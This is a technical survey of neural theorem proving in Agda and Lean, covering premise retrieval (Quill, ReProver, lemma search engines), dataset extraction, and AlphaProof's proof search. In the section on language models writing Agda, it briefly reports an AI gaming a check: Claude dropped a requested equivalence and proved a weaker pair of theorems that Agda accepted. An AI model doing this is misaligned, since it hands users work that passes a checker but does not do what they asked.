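+-comm zero (suc n) = cong suc (+-comm zero n)
```

If the tool removes everything to the right of the equals sign, the record contains the following (slightly simplified):

```
context     n : ℕ
goal        zero + suc n ≡ suc n + zero
term        cong suc (+-comm zero n)
premises    cong, suc, +-comm
```

The context lists the local variables, the term is what the human wrote, and the premises are the named results in that term. The tool also removes smaller pieces of the same line, so one line of proof gives several training examples. For instance, removing `+-comm zero n` leaves a goal that amounts to `n ≡ n + zero`.

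Each file's record also includes all the imported results, earlier results from the same file and private helper lemmas that its proofs could have used, with their types and definitions. The tool stores expressions as both syntax trees and text. Extraction is slow because it calls Agda's type checker repeatedly, and it failed on a few complex modules.

Kogkalidis and colleagues ran the tool on Agda's standard library, which covers subjects such as algebra and data types, and got 818 files. They dropped files without holes, files whose definitions refer to each other in a circle, and oversized training files. That left 481 files with 15,244 holes for training and 92 files with 4,120 holes for testing. The training set has less than a tenth as many examples as ASTactic had. For further tests, they extracted parts of two other libraries, Unimath (5,247 holes) and TypeTopology (1,983 holes),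 whose style and content are very different.

### Types without names

Quill reads only types. It turns a hole into a type by moving the context in front of the goal, so the hole above becomes

```
(n : ℕ) → zero + suc n ≡ suc n + zero
```

A hole now looks just like the statement of a lemma, and the same network can turn both into vectors and compare them.

The next problem is names. `(n : ℕ) → n + zero ≡ n` and `(k : ℕ) → k + zero ≡ k` are the same statement, and Agda treats them as such. A network that reads them as text sees different symbols and has to learn from examples that the difference doesn't matter. In *Structure-Aware Neural Representations of Agda Programs*, a short summary of the work, Kogkalidis and colleagues remark that variables might as well be called Alice and Bob. Quill reads both versions as this tree, in which every function takes one argument at a time:

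```
for all
├─ ℕ
└─ apply
   ├─ apply
   │  ├─ ≡
   │  └─ apply
   │     ├─ apply
   │     │  ├─ +
   │     │  └─ (variable from "for all")
   │     └─ zero
   └─ (variable from "for all")
```

Agda internally represents each variable as a number, found by counting outwards from where the variable is used to where it is introduced. In `(m n : ℕ) → m + n ≡ n + m`, n is 0 and m is 1. This gets rid of names, but the numbers are hard to learn from because 0 stands for different variables in different parts of a type. Quill therefore replaces each number with a pointer to the node that introduces the variable.

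Quill expresses positions with two matrices, L for a step left in the tree and R for a step right. The lower variable in the tree above is two steps to the right of the top, so its position is the product R·R. The upper one has the position R·L·R·L·R. Quill combines the matrices for the variable and for the node that introduces it, and applies the result to a single learned vector that all variables share. The calculation doesn't use the variable's name, so replacing n with k can't change the result.

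Quill handles references to other definitions, such as `+`, differently. It first calculates a vector for ℕ, then one for `+`, whose type mentions ℕ, and then one for the lemmas about `+`. Like Graph2Tac, it can handle definitions that weren't in its training data, but it uses only a definition's type, whereas Graph2Tac uses the definition itself. Addition and multiplication of natural numbers both have the type `ℕ → ℕ → ℕ`, so they get the same vector, and Quill can't distinguish the commutativity of addition from that of multiplication.

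The network itself is a modified Transformer, the design behind most language models. A Transformer updates the vector of each node by mixing in information from all the others, a process called attention. For every node i it calculates a query qᵢ and a key kᵢ, and node i takes more from node j when the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ is large. Quill first multiplies each of these vectors by the matrix P for the node's position:

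```
(P_i q_i) · (P_j k_j)   =   q_i · (P_iᵀ P_j) k_j
```

L and R only rotate or reflect vectors, so the transpose of P undoes P. If the paths to two nodes begin with the same steps, those steps cancel, leaving only the route through the tree from one node to the other. The network therefore represents the same sub-expression similarly wherever it occurs.

The second change saves computing time. A standard Transformer weights each pair of nodes by the exponential of the dot product, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the tree's size. Some types in the library have thousands of nodes. Quill replaces the exponential with the first terms of its Taylor series:

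```
exp(x)   ≈   1 + x + x²/2
```

With this formula, the network can add up the contributions of all the keys once and reuse the sum for every query, so the amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the tree.

Finally, Quill gives each pair of a hole and a lemma a score f. For each hole, training makes this quantity small:

```
Σ (used lemmas p)   −log [ e^f(p) / ( e^f(p) + Σ (unused lemmas u) e^f(u) ) ]
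```

The training loss is small when every lemma the human used scores well above all the lemmas the human didn't use. Quill has fewer than 6 million parameters, about a two-hundredth as many as Rango, and takes up 26 megabytes. Training took about 16 hours on one graphics card.

### How good the rankings are

Kogkalidis and colleagues measured ranking quality in two ways. Suppose Quill ranks the three premises of the example hole first, third and sixth. R-precision is the share of correct premises in the top places, counting as many places as there are premises to find. Two of the top three are correct, which gives 67%. Average precision is the mean of the shares of correct premises down to each correct one. Here the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which gives 72%.

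The table gives average precision for Quill and for versions with parts of the design removed. The five largest test files have their own column because they are bigger than anything in the training set.

| Model | Standard library | Five largest files | Unimath | TypeTopology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quill | 50.2% | 38.7% | 27.0% | 22.5% |
| Without the Taylor formula | 47.0% | 37.1% | 26.8% | 21.4% |
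| With positions in a sequence instead of a tree | 44.5% | 30.7% | 24.8% | 18.8% |
| With all variables alike | 35.8% | 25.5% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| With all three changes | 10.9% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 5.8% |

On the standard library, fewer than 1.5% of the candidates are relevant to an average hole, so 50.2% is far better than chance. Quill's R-precision there was 40.3%. Both measures probably understate how useful the rankings are, because a lemma that would also have worked counts as wrong if the human didn't use it.

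Removing the pointers for variables reduced performance more than any other single change. Without them, `m + n ≡ n + m` looks the same as `m + n ≡ m + n`, which is trivially true. Even so, this version kept about 70% of Quill's score on the standard library. Making all three changes together reduced performance far more than any one alone, which suggests that each part can partly compensate for the loss of the others.

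Like Rango, Quill did worse on unfamiliar projects. Its average precision on Unimath and TypeTopology was about half that on the standard library. This is a large drop for a design meant to generalize, although Kogkalidis and colleagues chose these libraries to be as unlike the training data as possible.

The paper describes its baselines as strong, but every baseline in the table is Quill with something removed. It does not compare Quill with k-NN, naive Bayes or a pretrained language model. It also does not test a version that reads names, since even the weakest baseline treats all variables alike. The experiment therefore shows that structure helps a network that cannot see names, but not that discarding the names was a good idea. Rango's results are a reason to doubt that it was, because matching the names in proof states worked much better there than a neural measure of similarity.

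The biggest gap is that nobody tested whether Quill leads to more finished proofs. It ranks lemmas but doesn't fill holes, and in 2024 it had no connection back to Agda. Kogkalidis and colleagues planned to combine it with Agda's built-in proof search, which would have made this test possible. Better rankings may not lead to many more proofs, since Rango did almost as well without its retrieved lemmas.

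### Language models writing Agda

Since then, Agda users have turned to general-purpose language models. There are few measurements of how well these models write Agda. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly people's descriptions of their own projects, with no success rate on a fixed set of theorems to compare with the figures for Coq.

The closest thing to a test is an informal one with models from early 2025. In *Using LLMs to try to automatically prove theorems in Agda*, satnam6502 describes a program that sends a model an exercise, runs Agda on the answer and returns any errors to the model. OpenAI's o3 solved basic textbook exercises at the first attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually needed five to ten attempts in its reasoning mode, and most models without such a mode solved nothing. One exercise was to prove that two statements about lists are equivalent. After four failures, Claude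 proved the two directions as separate theorems and left out the requested equivalence, and Agda accepted the file.

A year later, Brough (2026), in *Formalizing the Real Numbers in Homotopy Type Theory with Cubical Agda*, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for parts of an undergraduate thesis. Brough had to supply the strategy, writing out a proof step by step and naming the lemmas to use, and the agent turned it into Agda code that needed only minor cleanup. The agent also searched the library for lemmas from a description of the desired statement, a task close to the one Quill was built for, but Brough did not record how often it found the right one.

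Other researchers report a similar division of labour. For *Logical Relations on Display* (2026), Claude Code derived one construction from its mirror image and wrote examples, and the researchers reviewed all of it. For *Normal Forms and Complete Relations for Circuits in Agda* (2026), people wrote everything except one major module and some auxiliary code, which they produced with Claude Opus 4.8. In *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026), a development of at least 8,000 lines, Claude Fable filled in proof details for one algorithm after a person had written its main specification. *Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent, Codex, could prove lemmas but often did not reuse lemmas the researchers had already proved. Its Agda proofs tended to be long chains of equations with no intermediate results, but became more readable when the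 researchers split the work into steps.

In the largest experiment, *Autoformalizing the calculation of π₃(S²)*, Carranza, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Codex to write all the code for a proof of a classical result. It says that the mappings from a three-dimensional sphere to a two-dimensional one correspond to the integers, if two mappings count as the same whenever one can be continuously deformed into the other. The proof uses homotopy type theory, in which types behave like spaces and a proof that two things are equal is a path between them, so two proofs of the same equation can be different, unlike in Lean. Libraries for this theory are much smaller than Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so a model has less to learn from.

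Between June 3 and June 25, 2026, Codex completed the proof in agda-unimath, the library from which Quill's Unimath test came. The finished project contained about 28,000 lines of Agda code, none of it written by a person. The recorded cost, which leaves out the first six days, was $1,750. But people had to keep prompting Codex, and it got stuck for days on steps that mathematicians usually leave out. Pointing it to human proofs of the same results in a Coq library helped most. Carranza and colleagues concluded that the experiment succeeded because people had done this before. Codex was partly translating from Coq, which is useful for a language with little code of its own but is weaker evidence of whether it could have found the proofs alone.

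The library numbers these groups from zero, but Codex overlooked this in its plan and put the wrong group in the theorem statement. Claude Code caught the error, so the team used its plan instead. The tool that connected Codex to Agda was also unreliable. In the logs of 711 calls, Codex later found 290 instances of misleading behaviour, including 70 replies that reported success despite containing an Agda error. The team had seen this problem in earlier tests and counted a file as proved only if it had no holes and passed a separate run of Agda itself. Carranza and colleagues still consider the code too long and too poorly explained to add to the library.

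## LeanDojo: extracting training data from Lean and retrieving lemmas

Like Coq scripts, Lean scripts leave out the proof states between tactics. They also don't always give a lemma's full name. A proof may cite `nat.mod_self` as just `mod_self`, and Lean works out from the context which lemma the author meant.

In *LeanDojo*, Yang, Swope and colleagues (2023) recovered this information by recording it while Lean checked the library. Lean could already export proof states. To get the lemmas, they modified the elaborator, the part of Lean that fills in what the user leaves out, to log each lemma's full name and where the library defines it. They used the modified Lean only to collect data, so a mistake in it could not cause a false proof to be accepted later.

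Here are two steps from a theorem about the angle π/2, slightly simplified:

```
state        ⊢ -π < π / 2 ∧ π / 2 ≤ π
tactic       split
next state   ⊢ -π < π / 2
             ⊢ π / 2 ≤ π
lemmas       none

state        ⊢ -π < π / 2
tactic       linarith [pi_pos]
next state   no goals
lemmas       real.pi_pos  (trigonometric/basic.lean, line 122)
```

`split` divides the "and" into two goals. `linarith` proves linear inequalities, but it treats π as an unknown number, and the goal would be false if that number were negative. It therefore needs `pi_pos`, the lemma that π is positive. To write this step, a model has to supply the lemma's name.

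A trained prover also has to run its tactics in Lean, and the existing tool for this, lean-gym, rejected 21.1% of the correct human proofs that Yang and colleagues gave it. One of these proofs is in the `buffer` namespace, where `read` means `buffer.read`. lean-gym set up the theorem outside the namespace, where `read` means a different function. LeanDojo runs its tactics at the proof's original place in the file and wrongly rejected only 1.4%. Such errors matter in reinforcement learning because the model gets no reward for a correct proof that the tool rejects.

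### Extra training tasks from proof terms

Even when every state is recorded, human tactic steps are few by the standards of language models. Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, trained a model with 837 million parameters on such steps. After about a billion tokens, it stopped improving on new proofs and began to memorize its training proofs. Their remedy, PACT, extracts more training examples from the proof terms that Lean already builds.

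PACT goes through a proof term and removes one piece at a time, much as agda2train later did for Agda. Take the term for `left_zero`, the proof that 0 + n = n:

```
fun n => Nat.rec rfl (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih) n
```

Suppose PACT removes `congrArg Nat.succ ih` from a proof term. The model can then practise predicting the missing piece from the rest of the term. It can also practise predicting the piece's type (`0 + (k + 1) = k + 1`), the first lemma it applies (`congrArg`) or the local hypotheses it uses (`ih`). Two more tasks are to write the piece from the goal alone and to decide whether it uses a given lemma. Another two are to spell out everything that Lean leaves implicit in a goal or in a proof term. The ninth is to predict a theorem's name from its statement.

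With human tactics as its only Lean data, the model proved 32.2% of 3,071 test theorems. This rose to 44.0% when it trained on the nine tasks first and the tactics afterwards, and to 48.4% when everything was mixed together. With the mixture, the model could train on 71 billion tokens before it started to overfit. Han and colleagues also tried dropout, a standard way to reduce memorization by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. It reached only 33.6%, so the model had learned something useful from the proof terms.

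The test theorems came from a random split of Mathlib, which has the weakness also seen in Coq. In the five weeks after Han and colleagues extracted their data, contributors added 2,807 theorems to the library, and the model proved 37.1% of these. That figure understates the drop, because many of the new theorems were trivial. Lean's `refl` tactic, which proves equations by computation, solved 11.6% of the new theorems, compared with 1.1% of the original test set. The model proved about 30% of the new theorems that `refl` could not solve.

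### A test that requires unseen lemmas

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark from the October 2023 version of Mathlib for Lean 3. The benchmark contains 98,734 theorems with their proofs, 217,776 tactics, and 130,262 premises, which are the lemmas and definitions that a proof can cite. About 59% of the tactics cite at least one premise. They split the theorems in two different ways, each time setting aside 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

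The first split is random. Mathlib's file on quaternions illustrates the problem with it:

```
lemma conj_conj_mul : (a.conj * b).conj = b.conj * a
lemma conj_mul_conj : (a * b.conj).conj = b * a.conj
```

Both proofs are `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]`, so a model that has seen one can copy it for the other.

In the second split, every test proof uses at least one premise that no training proof uses. If `conj_conj_mul` is in the training data, `conj_mul_conj` can't be in the test set, because its proof uses no new premise. The prover can still look up the unseen premise in the library, but it can't have learned from examples when to use it. This is a narrower test than CoqGym's split by project, since the test proofs still share definitions and proof habits with the training data.

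### How ReProver finds and uses lemmas

ReProver, the prover in the LeanDojo paper, consists of a retriever and a tactic generator. Both start from ByT5, a public language model with 299 million parameters. ByT5 reads text byte by byte, which avoids trouble with Lean's many mathematical symbols.

The retriever uses a network f to turn the text of a proof state s or a premise p into a vector. It ranks premises by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

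```
cos(s, p)  =  f(s) · f(p)  /  ( |f(s)| |f(p)| )
```

Training proceeds in batches of eight states. Each state brings along one premise that the human used in the next tactic and three others, so a batch has 32 premises. The network compares every state with every premise and adjusts to make this sum small:

```
Σ (states i)  Σ (premises j)   ( l_ij  −  cos(s_i, p_j) )²
```

Here l_ij is 1 if the human used premise j at state i, and 0 otherwise. This objective is contrastive, meaning the network learns from the difference between right and wrong premises. Training turns a state's vector towards the vectors of the premises used at that state, and towards a right angle with the others.

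Two refinements improved the ranking. An early version often picked a wrong lemma from the same file as the right one, so Yang and colleagues took one of the three wrong premises from that file. They also restricted the search to accessible premises, which are those earlier in the theorem's file or in imported files, reducing the candidates from 130,262 to an average of 33,160.

On the unseen-lemma split, the first ten suggestions contained 27.6% of the premises the human used. This fell to 25.7% without the same-file examples and to 23.1% without the restriction to accessible premises. BM25, the word-matching formula in Rango, found 15.5%. Word matching worked better than a neural network for Rango, but Rango compares proof states with other proof states, which probably share more names than a goal and a useful lemma do.

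The tactic generator receives the proof state followed by the retrieved premises. The retriever supplies 100 premises, but only 10 to 15 fit into the input. The generator then writes 64 candidate tactics, and ReProver runs them in Lean. ReProver continues from the open state with the highest total log-probability, summed over the tactics that led to it. A state reached through two tactics with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 therefore comes before one reached through a single tactic with probability 0.1.

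### What retrieval added

Each prover had one attempt of ten minutes per theorem:

| Prover | Random split | Unseen-lemma split |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy`, a Mathlib tactic without machine learning | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% |

Retrieval raised the success rate by about three percentage points on either split, whereas the choice of split changed it by about 25. This is a modest gain for the component meant to handle unseen lemmas. Without retrieval, the system still proved 23.2% of the theorems in the harder test, presumably because many of them have another proof or because Mathlib's systematic names make some lemmas guessable.

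The comparison with GPT-4 was lopsided because GPT-4 had to suggest 35 tactics for each state from only the goal, the theorem's name and the file path, with no examples or retrieved lemmas. For a goal about an integral, its suggestions included `apply cos_slow_mono_on_pos`, which uses a lemma name that looks invented. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, since many of the human proofs were online before its training data ended. Yang and colleagues called their prompting naive, and the result is weak evidence of what a general-purpose model could do with access to the library.

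Training ReProver took five days (120 hours) on one graphics card, compared with more than 1,000 hours for earlier language-model provers. These figures exclude pretraining. Kripner and Straka (2026) estimate in *NanoProof* that pretraining ByT5 took nearly eight times as much computation as training ReProver. Yang and colleagues released their code, data and models, which no earlier group had done for a language-model prover.

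### Better records of the same proofs

LeanDojo stores each tactic as the human wrote it, and people often pack several steps into one. A `cases` block that runs over ten lines counts as a single tactic, which is a lot for a model to predict at once. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) introduced a tool that splits such blocks and turns each proof into a tree of separate goals. For example, it splits `rw [conj_mul, conj_conj]` into two rewrites.

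A prover can usually work on the goals in such a tree independently, but some goals depend on each other. Using transitivity to prove 2 ≤ 5 leaves the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, where ?m is a number not yet chosen. Choosing 7 makes the first goal true and the second impossible, so LeanTree keeps such goals together. The current dataset has 92,927 trees, and Kripner and Straka reran every one in Lean. They left out 9.5% of Mathlib's tactic proofs because they could not verify the converted versions.

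Their own prover exposed another fault in the software that connects models to Lean. The Lean REPL, a standard interface, accepted 12 incorrect proofs from the prover because it didn't call the kernel after each tactic. Lean itself rejects these proofs, so a final check of the complete file catches them, but they would count as successes during training.

*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) records more completely which lemmas a proof uses. LeanDojo records only the names in a tactic's text, so it misses the library lemmas that `simp`, Lean's simplifier, applies automatically. Zhu and colleagues take the lemmas from the finished proof term, as Kaliszyk's group had done for Coq. They also add the names in `rw` and `simp` calls, because some of those steps hold by computation and do not appear in the term. They used the data to train a retriever for LeanHammer,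 a Lean counterpart of CoqHammer. LeanHammer solved 21% more goals with this retriever than with existing premise selectors.

### How datasets age

In 2021, Han and colleagues counted about 46,000 lemmas and 21,000 definitions in Mathlib. By September 2026 it had more than 400,000 theorems and definitions, according to *Lean Finder V2* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Training on an old copy leaves out the additions, and some of what the model learned becomes wrong when names or tactics change.

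The largest incompatible change came in 2023, when the community finished moving Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4. In the example about π, `split` no longer divides an "and" into two goals, and `real.pi_pos` is now `Real.pi_pos`. Yang and colleagues had to extract a new dataset and retrain ReProver. On the Lean 4 version of the unseen-lemma split, ReProver proved 19.9% of the theorems, compared with 16.2% without retrieval, so retrieval helped about as much as before.

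Newer versions of Lean 4 cause smaller losses. When Kripner and Straka reused a public collection of about 102,500 training statements, most of them machine translations, 5,529 did not work with their version of Lean. Software also goes out of date. By August 2023, neither lean-gym nor the tool that Han and colleagues had used to record tactics supported the current Mathlib. In *LeanDojo-v2*, Hsiang, George and colleagues (2026) combined extraction, training and proof search in one library because so many research tools had become outdated. They replaced LeanDojo's interface to Lean with a newer one, Pantograph, and warn that new Lean versions often break existing code.

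Retrieval helps a prover keep up with changes to a library. When lemmas are renamed, a model that learned the old names in training needs retraining, while a search index only needs updating. LeanHammer's retriever, for instance, computes vectors for a user's new lemmas at run time.

### Lemma search for agents

ReProver's retriever takes a proof state as input, but people and coding agents usually search with a question. *A Semantic Search Engine for Mathlib4* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2024) presents an early search engine that accepts questions in plain language. Others followed, including *LeanExplore* (Asher, 2025) and *Lean Finder* (Lu, Emond and colleagues, 2025). Agents now use such engines as tools. Slides by Baudart, Gallego Arias and colleagues (2026), *Agentic approach for neural theorem proving in Rocq*, describe Numina-Lean-Agent, which gives Claude Code direct access to Lean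 and a search engine called LeanDex.

The hardest lemmas to find are those that share no words with the problem. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun et al., 2026) gives the example of proving that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) is irreducible, meaning that it doesn't factor over the integers, when p is prime. This is a cyclotomic polynomial, and Mathlib already has a proof that cyclotomic polynomials are irreducible, but the problem doesn't use that term. The paper's system therefore has a language model sketch a proof, searches for a lemma for each step, and revises the sketch if Mathlib lacks the lemmas it needs. The search uses general-purpose models, not trained on Mathlib, to compare the query with plain-language descriptions of the library's contents.

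On 69 theorems from recent additions to Mathlib, the first ten results covered 46.1% of the lemmas needed for the whole proof, compared with 5.5% for ReProver's retriever. However, ReProver's retriever was trained to find lemmas for the next tactic, and in this test it had to find lemmas for the whole proof from only the opening proof state.

Lu and colleagues focused on how people and agents phrase their searches. Real queries have a median length of about 15 tokens, compared with 82 for the descriptions used to train earlier engines. The short query "constant function invariant under input negation" fairly describes a Mathlib theorem that constant functions are even, but it moved the theorem from first place to seventh. Lu and colleagues trained a second model to write more queries like this, rewarding it when the query matched the theorem and the search engine ranked the theorem between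 sixth and hundredth. They then trained the engine on these queries and repeated the process. On short human-written queries, the share with the right result in the top ten rose from 76.0% to 89.3%.

Two experiments measured whether search leads to more proofs. Both used FATE-H, a set of 100 graduate-level algebra problems:

| Search tool | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fixed loop (Gao and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 5 as an agent (Lu and colleagues) |
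|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 34.0% |
| LeanExplore | not tested | 27.3% |
| Lean Finder | 12% | 30.7% |
| LeanSearch v2, plain search | 14% | 36.0% |
| LeanSearch v2 with proof sketches | 20% | not tested |
| Lean Finder V2 | not tested | 39.3% |

Search raised the weaker system's success rate up to fivefold. For the stronger one, the best tool added 5.3 percentage points and two of the tools lowered its success rate. Lu and colleagues explain that the agent uses part of its limited budget to call the tool and read the results, which helps only if the results are good. Even without a search engine, their agent could search the library's files for matching text and use Sonnet 5's knowledge of Mathlib. The fixed loop had no such access, so the better model alone does not explain the smaller benefit in the second experiment.

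The case for training a retriever specifically on Mathlib is weaker still. LeanSearch v2, which has no such training, scored only 3.3 points below Lean Finder V2. These figures are averages of three runs on 100 problems, and the group that built the winning tool ran the tests. Trained retrieval probably still helps a strong agent, but these results don't support Yang and colleagues' 2023 view that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

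Success rates may understate the benefit of retrieval. Gao and colleagues point out that a capable agent that can't find a lemma can often prove it again. The theorem then counts as solved, but Mathlib discourages duplicates, so someone would have to replace the new lemma with the existing one before the proof could be added to the library.

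## AlphaProof: reinforcement learning and proof search

ReProver and the provers for Coq learned from proofs written by people, which are scarce. AlphaProof, a Lean prover from Google DeepMind, produces most of its own training data by attempting millions of machine-translated problems and learning from the proofs that Lean accepts. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school pupils. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published in November 2025.

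### Goals that split

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, illustrate proof search with a small theorem: if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. Adapted to Lean 4, their proof looks like this:

```
h : n ≤ m
⊢ n + k ≤ m + k
│
│  induction k
│
├─ case zero    ⊢ n + 0 ≤ m + 0
│               exact h                      no goals
│
└─ case succ    ih : n + k ≤ m + k
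                ⊢ n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1)
                apply Nat.succ_le_succ
                ⊢ n + k ≤ m + k
                exact ih                     no goals
```

The tactic `induction k` leaves two goals, and the prover has to close both. At each goal, it needs only one tactic that works. The search space is therefore an AND–OR tree, where AND refers to the goals a tactic leaves and OR to the choice of tactics at each goal.

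A prover saves work by treating each open goal separately. A tactic usually acts on the first open goal, so a prover that treats the whole list as one state can't reach the last goal until it has closed the others. Separating the goals lets it work on them in any order. The exception, as in LeanTree, is goals that share an undecided value.

### Which tactic to try next

AlphaProof's search is based on that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. Both use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). In AlphaProof, each round of the search follows a path down the tree from the theorem to an unexplored state, runs tactics suggested by the model there, and then updates the estimates for every state on that path. The model guides the search with a policy, which gives each tactic a probability, and a value, which estimates how much work is left.

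Proofs are in some respects harder to search than chess games. Lample and colleagues point out that a chess position has a limited number of moves, while the number of possible tactics is unlimited. A weak move in chess can still lead to a win, but a bad tactic often leaves a goal that can't be proved, and the search may waste much of its time on that goal.

On the way down, the search has to weigh a tactic that looks promising against one that it has hardly tried. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, give the rule for an open prover modelled on AlphaProof. In simpler notation, each tactic gets this score, and the search picks the highest:

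```
score  =  γ^d  +  c · P · √N / (1 + n)
```

Here d is the estimated number of tactics still needed after this one, and γ is a number below 1, so the first term is large when the proof seems nearly finished. The first term is zero for a tactic that the search has never picked. P is the policy's probability for the tactic, N is the number of visits to the current state, and n is the number of times the search has picked this tactic there. The second term therefore favours tactics with high P and shrinks as n grows. The factor c sets the weight of exploration and grows slowly with N.

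Take γ = 0.9 and c = 1, and suppose that the model suggests two tactics for the theorem above. It gives 60% to `rw [Nat.add_comm n k]`, which only turns the goal into k + n ≤ m + k, and 40% to `induction k`. The tree then has four nodes: the theorem, the rewritten goal and the two cases of the induction. Suppose also that the model expects the rewritten goal to need 12 more tactics, the zero case 1 and the successor case 3. For the induction, d is 3, because only the longest branch counts. If these estimates don't change, the first four choices at the theorem are:

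| Visits so far (N) | Score of the rewrite | Score of the induction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.60 = 0.60 | 0 + 0.40 = 0.40 | rewrite |
| 2 | 0.28 + 0.42 = 0.71 | 0 + 0.57 = 0.57 | rewrite |
| 3 | 0.28 + 0.35 = 0.63 | 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 | induction |
| 4 | 0.28 + 0.40 = 0.68 | 0.73 + 0.40 = 1.13 | induction |

At first the policy alone determines which tactic the search tries, and it ranks the wrong one, the rewrite, highest. After two visits the rewrite has lost this advantage, and the search tries the induction. The induction's value estimate is so much better that the search then stays with it. Once the search has looked at both cases of the induction, it tends to work on the harder one first, because a proof of the easy case is useless if the hard one fails.

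Lample and colleagues instead define a goal's value as the probability that the prover can solve it, and they score a split by multiplying the values of all the goals the tactic leaves. Two goals at 90% and 60% score 54%. This treats the goals as independent and penalizes a tactic that breaks a problem into many easy parts, since ten goals at 90% each score only 35%. When only the longest branch counts, ten goals that need one tactic each score no worse than one such goal.

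The rule can only choose among tactics that the model has already suggested, and the right one may be missing. AlphaProof therefore goes back for more suggestions at states that it visits often, which the team calls progressive sampling. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, the search asks again whenever

```
M  ≤  C · N^α
```

where M is the number of times it has already asked at this state. NanoProof, a small open prover that copies AlphaProof's search, uses C = 0.1 and α = 0.6 and gets six tactics at a time. By this formula, a state gets a second batch after 47 visits and a third after 148.

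A search can also loop back to an earlier goal, for example by applying `Nat.add_comm` twice. NanoProof, built by Kripner and Straka, discards any tactic that leads to a goal already on the path from the theorem. In one run, this removed 18% of the tactics that Lean had accepted.

### From GPT-f to HyperTree Proof Search

In 2020, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever introduced GPT-f, which combined a language model with a best-first search like ReProver's. It proved 56.5% of a held-out set of theorems in Metamath, a proof assistant whose only rule is to substitute expressions for variables.

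GPT-f's successor was trained by expert iteration, in which a prover attempts a collection of statements, keeps the proofs that the checker accepts, trains on them and tries again. People have to supply only the statements. If these range from easy to hard, the early rounds solve the easy ones, and training on those proofs helps the prover solve harder ones. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), by Polu and others, tested this with computer-generated inequalities of graded difficulty and with competition problems. For the same amount of computation, alternating search and training solved more problems than search alone. The target competition problems came from miniF2F, a benchmark with 244 validation problems and 244 test problems.

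HyperTree Proof Search, by Lample and colleagues at Meta, replaced GPT-f's best-first search with one inspired by AlphaZero that treats each goal separately. It follows all the goals of a chosen tactic at once, rather than a single path as in ordinary MCTS, so one pass can finish a whole proof. It also trained its model continuously while the searches were running. It solved 65.4% of the held-out Metamath theorems after training on human proofs, and 82.6% after online training. The online training consisted of attempts at the same held-out theorems, so the second figure doesn't measure performance on new problems, though the model never saw the human proofs of those theorems. HyperTree Proof Search also raised the best result on a set of Lean competition problems from 31% to 42%, again after training on the same problems.

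### Where AlphaProof's problems come from

Expert iteration needs a large supply of formal statements, and people had formalized few competition problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the team fine-tuned Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, and gave it about a million. By the time of the *Nature* paper, the collection had reached 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). That is about 80 statements per problem, if the number of problems stayed the same.

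Many of these translations are presumably wrong, but a wrong translation can still be a good exercise. Take the problem "show that x² ≥ x for every positive whole number x". A careless translation might let x be any positive real number:

```
∀ x : ℝ, x > 0 → x ^ 2 ≥ x
```

This statement is false, since x = 1/2 would give 1/4 ≥ 1/2. But it is still precise, and Lean can check a disproof as reliably as a proof. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement, so it can learn from this one by finding a counterexample. If it only looked for proofs, it would use all its compute for the statement and learn nothing.

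Some mistranslated statements add little to training. For example, a statement with contradictory assumptions has a short, uninteresting proof. But a mistranslation cannot put a false proof into the training data, because AlphaProof learns from proofs of the formal statement and never uses the original text. Faithful translation is essential only when someone wants the answer to a particular problem.

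### The main training loop

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes AlphaProof's network as an encoder–decoder, a Transformer in which one part reads the proof state and the other writes tactics. Before reinforcement learning starts, such a prover has to learn to write tactics that Lean will accept. NanoProof, for instance, first trains on general mathematical text and then on human-written proof steps.

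The system then repeats the following steps:

1. A scheduler picks a statement. At first it tries each one a few times. Later it mostly leaves out statements that the prover has solved several times in a row and those it has never solved, so that most of the work goes into problems at the edge of the prover's ability.
2. The prover searches for a proof or a disproof.
3. If the search succeeds, Lean's verdict makes the result safe to use. Every step of the proof becomes a training example, consisting of the state, the tactic that worked and the length of the longest branch below it.
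4. The network trains on these examples. The tactics improve the policy, and the lengths improve the value.

The loop works because the search is better than the policy alone. In the induction example, the policy gave the rewrite a higher probability, but the search found a proof using `induction k`. Training on that proof makes `induction k` more likely for similar goals, so the next search starts with better guesses and can reach longer proofs.

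The reward is −d, where d is now the depth of the whole proof tree. It favours short proofs, but only weakly discourages useless steps. In one of NanoProof's runs, Kripner and Straka could remove steps from 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. The prover needed 30 tactics to show that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), and three of them were enough:

```
rw [← sub_eq_zero]
ring_nf
norm_num
```

NanoProof stores only the shortened version, so that the network doesn't learn to imitate the detours.

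### Training on one hard problem

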